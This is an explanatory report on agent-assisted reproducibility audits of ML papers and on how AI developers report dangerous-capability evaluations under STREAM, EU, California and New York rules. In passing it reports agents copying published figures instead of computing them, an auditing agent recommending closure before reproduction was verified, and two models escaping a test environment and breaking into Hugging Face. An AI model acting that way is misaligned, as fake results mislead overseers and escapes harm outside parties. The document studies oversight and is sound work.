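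Human reviewers raised 20 issues across ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. That paper's checklist listed several scripts as available, but its authors admitted that the scripts were missing, then supplied them and corrected the checklist. Comparing the checklist with the paper could not have revealed this error.

All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, but in six cases the agent recommended closure after confirming that the missing code had arrived, with full reproduction still unverified. The human reviewers also had to correct the agent when it reported one calculation as missing that was elsewhere in the authors' code.

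#### The checklist as an input to the test

At STAI-X, the agent learned from the authors' answers where to look and what to expect. To see how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers with issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Each audit covered the same 39 results.

With completed checklists, the agent decided in 58.1% of its assessments that the authors needed to act, compared with 71.8% with blank ones. It made fewer requests with completed checklists for 13 results, more for three and the same number for 23. If the checklist made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time, but this assumes that the results are independent, and results from the same paper are not fully independent.

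Making fewer requests is an improvement only if the omitted ones were unnecessary, and at least one was needed. In one paper's checklist, the authors said to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents with the checklist did so without rerunning the experiments, and so missed a discrepancy. One agent without the checklist traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

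A checklist can also expose a fault. The authors had promised a script for one figure, but it was missing. All three agents with the checklist asked for the script, while an agent with a blank form noticed it was missing but considered it unimportant.

The agent's judgement also varied between audits run under the same conditions. In the three audits with completed checklists, it decided that 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results needed action. A team could therefore receive a request in one audit and not in the next, which is another reason to have people approve the requests.

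MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, ran a similar audit. According to Dong and colleagues, an agent identified problems, authors fixed or clarified them, and the agent then checked their responses. For some papers, the agent read training logs instead of repeating the full training. These logs are more detailed than a Yes on a form, but they still come from the authors.

### Thousands of reproductions in 19 days

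In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML that year. Participants gave a paper to a coding agent and published a logbook of the agent's experiments. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told agents to attempt a reproduction even if a paper's authors had released no code or data.

An automated judge then assessed each claim. Under the rules published by Hugging Face (2026), participants earned two points for fully reproducing a claim and two for fully disproving it, so they had no incentive to favour either result. A small-scale test earned one point. Participants could replace the language model in a paper with a similar one and still get full credit, if the model was not the paper's own contribution. Some reproductions that earned full credit therefore tested a slightly different system.

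Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. For comparison, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), where researchers submit papers on reproducibility, accepted 16 papers for NeurIPS 2026.

| Automated verdict | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
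| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim disproved or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The project found errors, including a flawed theorem and code that trained a model on a different objective from the one in the paper's theory. Several authors confirmed errors in their papers and began to correct them.

The verdicts are much less reliable than a careful reproduction. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing materials and small-scale tests. In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant ran ten problems through a model and argued this was a fair substitute for testing claims about language models, because it needed no GPU.

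The conflicting verdicts often seem to come from different tests of the same claim. In a forum thread started by ProCreations, another user recounted the results and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as both verified and disproved. One was a mathematical claim about a range of values up to and including 2/3. One participant tested 2/3 and found the claim failed there. Another tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, treated a miss at 0.66 as a sign that the process had not yet settled, and got a verdict of verified. The judge graded each logbook on the evidence in it, so neither verdict was a judgment of the paper itself.

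Some accusations were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. At STAI-X, a person looked at each accusation before the authors saw it, and the discussion was private. At ICML, the verdicts were public and automated, and the organisers promised to verify only the winners.

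Another large project had harsher results. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that a team called SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. The team completed 105 reproductions, but reproduced more than 80% of the paper's claims in only eight of them.

Wang and colleagues matched a higher share of results, 70%, in a sample of other highly rated papers from the same conference, but they had excluded papers with missing materials or heavy computing needs. SAI's failures included missing files, incomplete instructions and code that would not run, so a low score from SAI combines results that turned out differently with results that it could not test.

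Cost also limits this approach. Huxiu gives a median of about $8,900 for fully reproducing one paper, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. At the median price, checking 1,000 papers would cost almost $9 million.

Agents can also match a paper's results without reproducing them, because the expected numbers are in the paper. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social science papers in which agents sometimes returned the published figures even though missing materials made reproduction impossible. Baek and Pradel's system checks whether the agent calculated a result or copied a stored value.

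### What a fair comparison would need

The STAI-X experiment came closest to comparing checking with asking, but it varied the checklist and audited every paper. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a small randomised study that did not test a checklist. Four people reviewed a deliberately corrupted paper with access to its code, and four others had both the code and an AI auditor.

In medicine, the small *BMJ Open* trial made the right comparison, between a checklist alone and a checklist followed by specific requests. But its checker read the text without rerunning any analyses.

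The ten STAI-X papers with faults give a rough idea of how often faults remain after a checklist alone, since the authors had completed theirs before the audit. These papers make up 28% of the 36, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 44%. The true share was probably higher, because the agents had so little time. But authors who expect an audit may behave differently from authors who only fill in a form. They may prepare their code more carefully, or leave the mistakes for the auditor to find. To measure the benefit of auditing, a conference would have to audit a random half of its papers, tell authors in advance which half they were in, and have independent people test the final code from both halves.

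### Records that authors cannot change

Even a successful rerun doesn't prove that the authors got their published numbers from the code they released. In May 2026 Keita and Homan proposed that conferences require a record of the original run that authors can't later alter or deny. They call this property nonrepudiation, a term from computer security.

Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside the authors' program. It records the output, processor use and a digital fingerprint of the code, which changes if a single character does. It then sends a fingerprint of the whole record to an independent service, which signs it with a key that the authors never hold. If the authors later edit a score, the record no longer matches the signature. The training data stays on the authors' computer.

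The record also includes the number of runs, counting failed ones. This could expose a team that trained a model with 20 seeds and reported only the best result, which rerunning the winning seed would not reveal. The team could still keep its other runs out of the record by doing them without the tool.

Keita and Homan admit that their software can't stop someone who tampers with the operating system. It also doesn't reliably detect a program that keeps the processors busy and prints invented scores. They argue that someone who cheats this way still does most of the work of real research. That seems too optimistic, because the hard part of research is usually finding a method that works, and a cheat could train any model and print a better score. The tool also can't detect a badly designed experiment, so it would give a valid signature to a score inflated by leaked test questions.

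Keita and Homan answer the complaint about extra work by saying that authors only have to add a short prefix to the command they already use. This is a fair answer for a single experiment, but the count of runs is informative only if a team uses the tool throughout a project. Some people worry about giving one organisation too much power over what counts as a valid result. Keita and Homan take this objection seriously and suggest several independent signing services whose records would inform reviewers but not bind them.

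Under the proposal, companies with trade secrets could provide a minimal record of the final scores, dates, software versions and seeds, without details of the hardware. But the tool uses evidence of hardware activity to flag fake training, so these companies would be the hardest to check.

Signed records could help most with large training runs, since hardly anyone can afford to repeat them, but these runs are also much harder to record. One of the published examples is a language model with 15 million parameters, trained on a single GPU in 2 hours and 23 minutes. Companies train their largest models on thousands of processors for weeks or months, and restart after failures. A record of such a run would have to connect all the machines and restarts to one final score. Keita and Homan estimate that conferences could make signed records compulsory three to eight years after first adopting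 them.

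## What are AI developers asked to report about safety evaluations, and do they?

Most leading AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and describe the results in a model report (also called a model card or system card). The European Union and California now require some reporting of this kind, but STREAM, a detailed standard for what a report should say about each test, is voluntary. Three researchers scored some of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. In the scores they quote for individual tests, the reports fully or partly met between about a quarter and just over half of the applicable requirements.

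### What a reader needs to know about a test

Take an invented case. A company writes that its new model scored 48% on a virology test and concludes that the model would be of little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Readers can't tell whether 48% is a low score. Now suppose that the company reports the same test in full:

| What readers need | What the full report says |
|---|---|
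| What the test covers | 120 short-answer questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, with one printed as an example |
| Which model the company tested | The public version, and a copy without the training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Tools and effort | Web search, and three weeks spent improving the instructions to the model |
| Scoring | Two virologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it |
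| Results | Public version: 48%, with 35 questions refused. Other copy: 71% (95% interval 63% to 79%) |
| How people perform | Twelve virologists with web access averaged 55% |
| What would change the decision | The company wrote down in advance that a score above the virologists' average would require stronger safeguards |

The full report leads to the opposite conclusion. The model did better than the virologists, and the public version scored low mainly because it declined to answer. Of the 85 questions it answered, it got 58 (68%) right. Refusals offer some protection, but users often find ways around them, so testing only the public version can understate what a determined person could get out of the model.

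The testers' effort matters for the same reason. Elicitation is researchers' term for drawing out a model's best performance, which includes writing better instructions, providing tools and allowing several attempts. A low score after an afternoon's work may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. If the company had not fixed its threshold in advance, it could have seen the 71% and then decided that only scores above 75% were worrying.

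### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard meant to prevent overly brief reports of safety evaluations. It cites CONSORT and the NeurIPS checklist as precedents. McCaslin and colleagues based their draft on common faults in earlier model reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking.

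STREAM has 28 requirements in six groups:

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability? |
| Test design and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and did anyone check it? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test? |
| Results | 3 | How uncertain is the score, and how many times did the company run the test? |
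| Comparison with people | 5 | How many people took the test, and what were their qualifications? |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long did the safety team have to consider the results before release? |

A test has to meet at most 23 of the 28 requirements, because some apply only in certain cases. Three apply only if people grade the answers, three only if a model does, three only if the company compares the tested model with people, and two only if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so it has to meet at most 20.

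For each requirement, a report earns half a point if it contains everything in a minimum list, and a full point if it also contains all or most of a longer list. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, with its level stated. The longer list adds the number of runs, and figures that readers can find in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty earns nothing, because details from the longer list can't make up for a missing minimum.

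The information also has to be in the model report itself. Even if a test's designers published scores for human experts in their own paper, the company has to repeat them, because a reader who has to collect the facts from several papers will often miss some.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make box-ticking difficult by replacing vague questions with specific ones. A company can answer "does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost any sentence, so the researchers instead ask for details such as the question writers' experience. They wrote a sample answer for every requirement, and many needed only a few sentences.

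As McCaslin and colleagues note, even a perfect score doesn't mean that a test was good or that a model is safe. For instance, a company that uses a model to grade the answers can earn full credit without checking the grades against human experts, as long as it discloses this and briefly explains why.

#### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of the information that readers need could also help an attacker. A sample question might mention a useful laboratory technique, and a full account of the elicitation might explain how to get around a model's safeguards.

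STREAM lets companies withhold such details without losing credit if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The company then includes in its report a statement from that body about what it saw. For sample questions, the company can instead black out the sensitive parts, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on the wording of the statement. "We received the company's instructions to the model" confirms only that a document exists. "We reviewed the instructions and think that they drew out the model's full ability" is much more useful. The reviewing body needs time and skill to make that judgement, and readers have to trust that it is independent.

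### Is the test itself any good?

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, makes ten recommendations and provides a checklist for people who design such tests. The checklist applies when they are deciding what to measure. STREAM, which is for companies describing tests they have already run, does not cover that step.

Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only for known problems with fixed prompts, and 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

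One recommendation is to adjust refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of test prompts that a model answers by the share of real conversations that involve the subject:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the refusal rate was 95.1% for hateful content and 84.8% for sexual content. Those rates look fairly similar, but sexual content was about 40 times as common in the conversations. The formula gives about 7 answered requests per 100,000 conversations for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence and extremism, but its own inputs give about 900 and 150, which reverses their order.)

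The adjustment assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which may not be true. The adjustment also works poorly for rare disasters. Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, so the calibrated frequency would be tiny even if the model answered readily. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity, which would help, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a very unlikely catastrophe.

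### What is binding in December 2026?

Neither STREAM nor the benchmark checklist has legal force. Developers' legal duties come from the EU's AI Act and US state laws, and developers also have a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| | What developers report | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Risks, analysis and safeguards, before release | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office, which can also test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
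| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, at release | The public | The state attorney general, who can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
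| White House accord | Findings of internal teams and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's own board | An auditor that the company hires | None |

#### The European Union

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its safety-testing duties cover only models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to be one. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

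Companies must comply with the act, but signing the code of practice is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can sign the code as a way of meeting their obligations or show by other means that they comply. Companies that sign agree to give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. Companies must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

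Companies that sign the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This goes further than a reporting standard, because a company can't meet it merely by admitting that its test was weak.

The duties began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

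The office can also learn about problems from the public, companies that build on someone else's model and whistleblowers, through new channels described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. These channels may prove useful. After two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

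#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a company releases a new model of this size, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally.

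The law lets companies decide much of what goes into a summary. It doesn't require the number of questions in a test, the experts' scores or the result that would have changed the decision, so a company could probably comply with something close to the short report in the virology example. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that reported the 48% and hid the 71%.

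Companies in California can also withhold details to protect trade secrets or security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under STREAM, an independent body has to see the withheld details when the report comes out.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Companies' duties under the act begin on 1 January 2027.

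#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

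None of these layers requires a company to publish anything or send its test results to the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

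Companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing the audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined a single test. Auditors with good access could still find problems that no reader of a model report would notice, but the public may never learn what they found.

### How complete are model reports?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them judged every requirement independently, and all three then resolved the differences. For Gemini, one person made the first assessment. The three sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

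Of the 23 requirements in their summary, eight were fully met for at least one test in one of the reports. Another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. This "best current practice" flatters the companies, since it combines the best parts of all three reports. Single tests did worse:

| Report | Test | Requirements at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
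| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These percentages count partly met requirements as fully met. Under STREAM's own scoring, those requirements earn half a point, so the percentages would be lower wherever a report met only the minimum.

No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion, though these are among the most useful details for a sceptical reader. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know what combination of results would have changed the overall judgement. They suggest that companies may leave out sample questions and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons, or because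 they worry that published questions will end up in training data. Publishing a single sample question would do little harm even if it ended up there.

#### What the omissions hid

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had, so that comparison probably makes the model look better than it is.

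The o3 report shows how much the format of a test can matter. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation after the report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but readers could not have known that the two models might score differently on the harder one.

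For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the test asked for facts anyone could look up or for the planning a real attacker would need. A test that short is also imprecise. If a model gets half of 33 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 17 percentage points in each direction.

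#### How far do these results apply?

Reed and colleagues scored a small, favourable sample of reports that were among the most detailed at the time. They note that some other companies had published no report for their flagship model or had said too little to score. They scored only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, so the results may not apply to tests for hacking or deception. Two of the three researchers had led work on STREAM and the third had helped write it, so they knew the standard well but were not neutral about whether its criteria are the right ones.

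All three reports also came out before STREAM, so the scores are a baseline, not a measure of whether the companies complied with it.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more companies but covers safety tests in less detail. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, which also cover training data, computing resources and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition used new indicators and added several companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that any company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

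Developers also sometimes publish reports after a model's release, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a model report, saying it was not a frontier model. California's law now requires large developers to publish their summaries no later than the release, but only for models above its computing threshold.

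No published study appears to have compared model reports from before and after STREAM, the EU code or California's law. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended that others repeat the scoring on newer models. Rescoring the same companies' newer reports would show whether reporting has improved. It could not easily separate the effects of STREAM from those of the new laws, because the EU's duties began in the same month STREAM appeared and California's followed five months later.

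## What does the evidence imply for mandatory safety reporting?

A legal duty to report will probably get most AI developers to publish something. Experience in medicine suggests that many reports will still be late, missing or selective unless someone with authority follows up. The closest precedent is a US law that requires researchers to post clinical trial results in a public register.

### A legal duty to publish trial results

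The law dates from 2007 and covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices under the authority of the FDA, the US medicines regulator. It exempts the earliest trials, such as phase 1 drug studies. Whoever is responsible for a trial, usually its sponsor, has to post summary results and side effects on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The FDA can now fine sponsors up to $15,107 a day, according to *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

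For the first ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered, so nobody could measure compliance reliably. The government settled this with a detailed rule that took effect in January 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) applied the rule's criteria to every trial in the register and found that 4,209 were due to report by 16 September 2019.

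| Results | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trials that reported on time had not risen since July 2018. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% on time. DeVito and colleagues checked only whether results were in the register, not whether they were accurate or complete.

A more recent count looks slightly better. The FDA said in a press release that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results (FDA, 2026). This figure is hard to compare with the 36.2%, because the FDA may have selected trials differently. The share without results can also fall even if sponsors behave no better, since by 2026 the sponsors of many overdue trials had had years to submit results late. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*,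 Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre when he wrote it, says that reporting improved after the 2017 rule but that many trials still don't comply.

The FDA has rarely used its enforcement powers. It starts with a private warning, called a pre-notice, and can follow it with a formal notice and then a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years and eight formal notices. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices lists eight recipients and no fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

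Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to do more. According to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024), the group wanted at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than the FDA has sent in total. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but would not commit to fines. The FDA has become somewhat more active since. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026 and noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

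### Do warnings and public tracking work?

Sponsors who receive a warning usually report their results. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all the pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 57 recipients with missing results, more than 90% had posted them by August 2021, and those who responded typically took about three weeks. There was no comparison group, and some of these sponsors would have reported eventually. But they had already missed a legal deadline, so a response within weeks of a letter is unlikely to be a coincidence.

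A plain reminder has a smaller effect. In a randomised trial from 2014, Maruani and colleagues emailed investigators about their duty to post results. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the email group had results, compared with 14% of the others, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. The FDA's warnings may have worked better because the agency could impose fines, or because it chose whom to warn.

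Publishing the names of late sponsors seems to do little by itself. In early 2018, DeVito's group launched a website that lists every overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. Compliance levelled off that July and stayed flat for at least the next 14 months. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the site's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Average compliance rose by only 2.17% in about three months, and the report includes no comparison group. A tracker also needs upkeep, and this one went without updates from February 2024 until March 2025, according to the Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025).

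A similar tracker for European trials worked much better in Britain, where politicians took it up. In January 2019 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies telling them to post their missing results by the summer, and announced a public hearing where those that hadn't could be asked to explain why. In *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) followed 20 of the universities and found that the average share of due trials with results rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

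Those averages exaggerate the change, because a university with one due trial counts as much as one with 61. If we pool the trials in Keestra and colleagues' data, the share rose from 51% (119 of 232) to 93% (737 of 796). That is still a large improvement, and the letters probably caused much of it. Universities elsewhere in Europe had the same duty to report, but an assessment of 26 major research institutions found an average of only 28%.

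Keestra and colleagues also point out that British universities had posted results for only about 10% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry the letters did not mention. Almost none of those trials were legally required to report results, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains, so the low rate could reflect the lack of a legal duty as well as the registry's absence from the letters.

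### Are AI developers like scientific authors?

Developers should be easier to supervise than conference authors because there are far fewer of them. Even if the EU's safety duties applied to 15 companies, the top of the drafters' estimate, and each released four models a year, a regulator would receive only 60 reports a year. Spending 40 hours on each would take 2,400 hours, little more than one full-time job. A conference with thousands of submissions can't give each paper that much attention.

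Governments can also test models directly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests leading systems before and after release and works with companies to fix the weaknesses it finds, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Reviewers of a clinical trial have no comparable way to check its results because they can't rerun the trial.

Large organisations with specialised staff also tend to be better at reporting. DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting a trial on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for other differences. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of the smallest sponsors. Tidmarsh attributes large companies' better reporting to their regulatory departments. Leading AI developers can afford similar departments.

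The threat of penalties is less certain to help. The FDA had the power to fine sponsors daily but apparently never used it, and it is too early to know how the EU will use its new power to fine developers.

Developers will probably make fewer frank admissions than scientific authors and give more vague answers. Many authors told the Nature journals that they had not blinded their experiment or calculated a sample size, and they faced few consequences. A developer that admits it barely tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities risks bad publicity, a delayed release or a regulator's questions.

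A developer can also leave out whole tests. If a company runs ten tests for dangerous abilities, gets worrying scores on two and describes only the other eight in full, every test that readers can see will get a perfect score for completeness. Sponsors of clinical trials can't hide one so easily, because they have to register it. DeVito and colleagues could identify the 1,523 missing results only because the trials were in the register.

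Regulators could have developers list their planned tests in advance. This would help only if someone later compared the list with the report. In medicine, where trial outcomes are registered in advance, giving reviewers the registered outcomes did not clearly make the published outcomes more likely to match them.

How much of this evidence matters depends on why reports go missing. Reminders would help developers that forget to report, but finding deliberately hidden results takes audits. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the 2026 press release that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Neither side gives figures. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company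 ran them. Companies may have been hiding those results, or they may have reported everything else on time and left only the difficult trials overdue.

Journal editors have a lot of influence over authors because they can reject their papers. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to publish a model report, so a regulator has similar influence only if it can delay or restrict the model.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

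The table grades the evidence for six possible features of a reporting rule. "Trial evidence" means researchers tested something close to the feature in a randomised trial. "Observational evidence" means they saw results change or differ without random assignment. "Argument" means the case rests mainly on reasoning. All of the trial evidence comes from medicine, and nobody appears to have tested any of these features on AI developers.

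| Feature | Support | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items | Argument | No direct comparison of short and long forms |
| A named person who checks | Trial evidence | Small trials at two medical journals |
| Completion before the release decision | Argument | Indirect evidence from students planning trials |
| Public answers | Observational evidence, mixed | Large gains in Britain, little change in the US |
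| Random audits | Argument | Audits find faults, but no test of their effect on behaviour |
| Access to logs | Argument | Logs could reveal omissions, but no test of their use |

A safety reporting form with fewer items leaves a checker more time for each answer. The Nature journals had success with a short checklist, but we can't tell whether its length was the reason. For AI developers, the items most worth keeping are those whose answers could reverse a conclusion, such as which version of the model the company tested and what score would have changed its decision.

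Specialists who checked papers at *BMJ Open* and *Medicina Clínica* improved them, whereas reminders to ordinary reviewers have not clearly helped. A regulator should therefore employ named people who have the time and skill to read each report and can insist on an answer. Under the White House accord, each company instead chooses its own auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

Support is weaker for naming someone inside the company to be responsible for reporting. Tidmarsh's comparison of sponsors is observational, and Wicks and Clissold's advice to assign responsibility clearly is based on experience. A commentary quoted by the University of Oxford proposes a senior "transparency officer" who would help investigators report on time. This officer could prevent oversights but could not easily expose an employer that wanted to hide something.

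A safety report can influence a release decision only if the people deciding have read it, so the report should be due before that decision. DeVito and colleagues found that clinical trial sponsors, especially companies, posted many more results as the legal deadline approached. If AI developers behave the same way and their deadline is the day of release, many will finish the report after they have decided to release. The Barcelona students' fuller protocols suggest that early prompts help, though those students had no product to launch.

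If the report is due early and the company keeps training the model after the tests, the report will describe a version that nobody uses. A rule would need to require an update and define how large a change to the model calls for new tests.

The British universities improved after publicity came with a deadline and the prospect of a hearing, while little changed under the American tracker, which relied on publicity alone. Publishing the answers also lets outsiders find mistakes, as happened when researchers added human scores to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator would still have to read the most dangerous details privately.

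With so few developers, a regulator could read every report, but it would not have the resources to rerun every test. It could audit a random sample instead. If it audited 12 of the 60 reports each year, a company with four reports would have about a 60% chance of at least one audit. That should discourage false statements if an audit is likely to detect them and the penalty is serious. The STAI-X audit doesn't show whether the possibility of an audit makes people more careful, because the organisers audited every paper.

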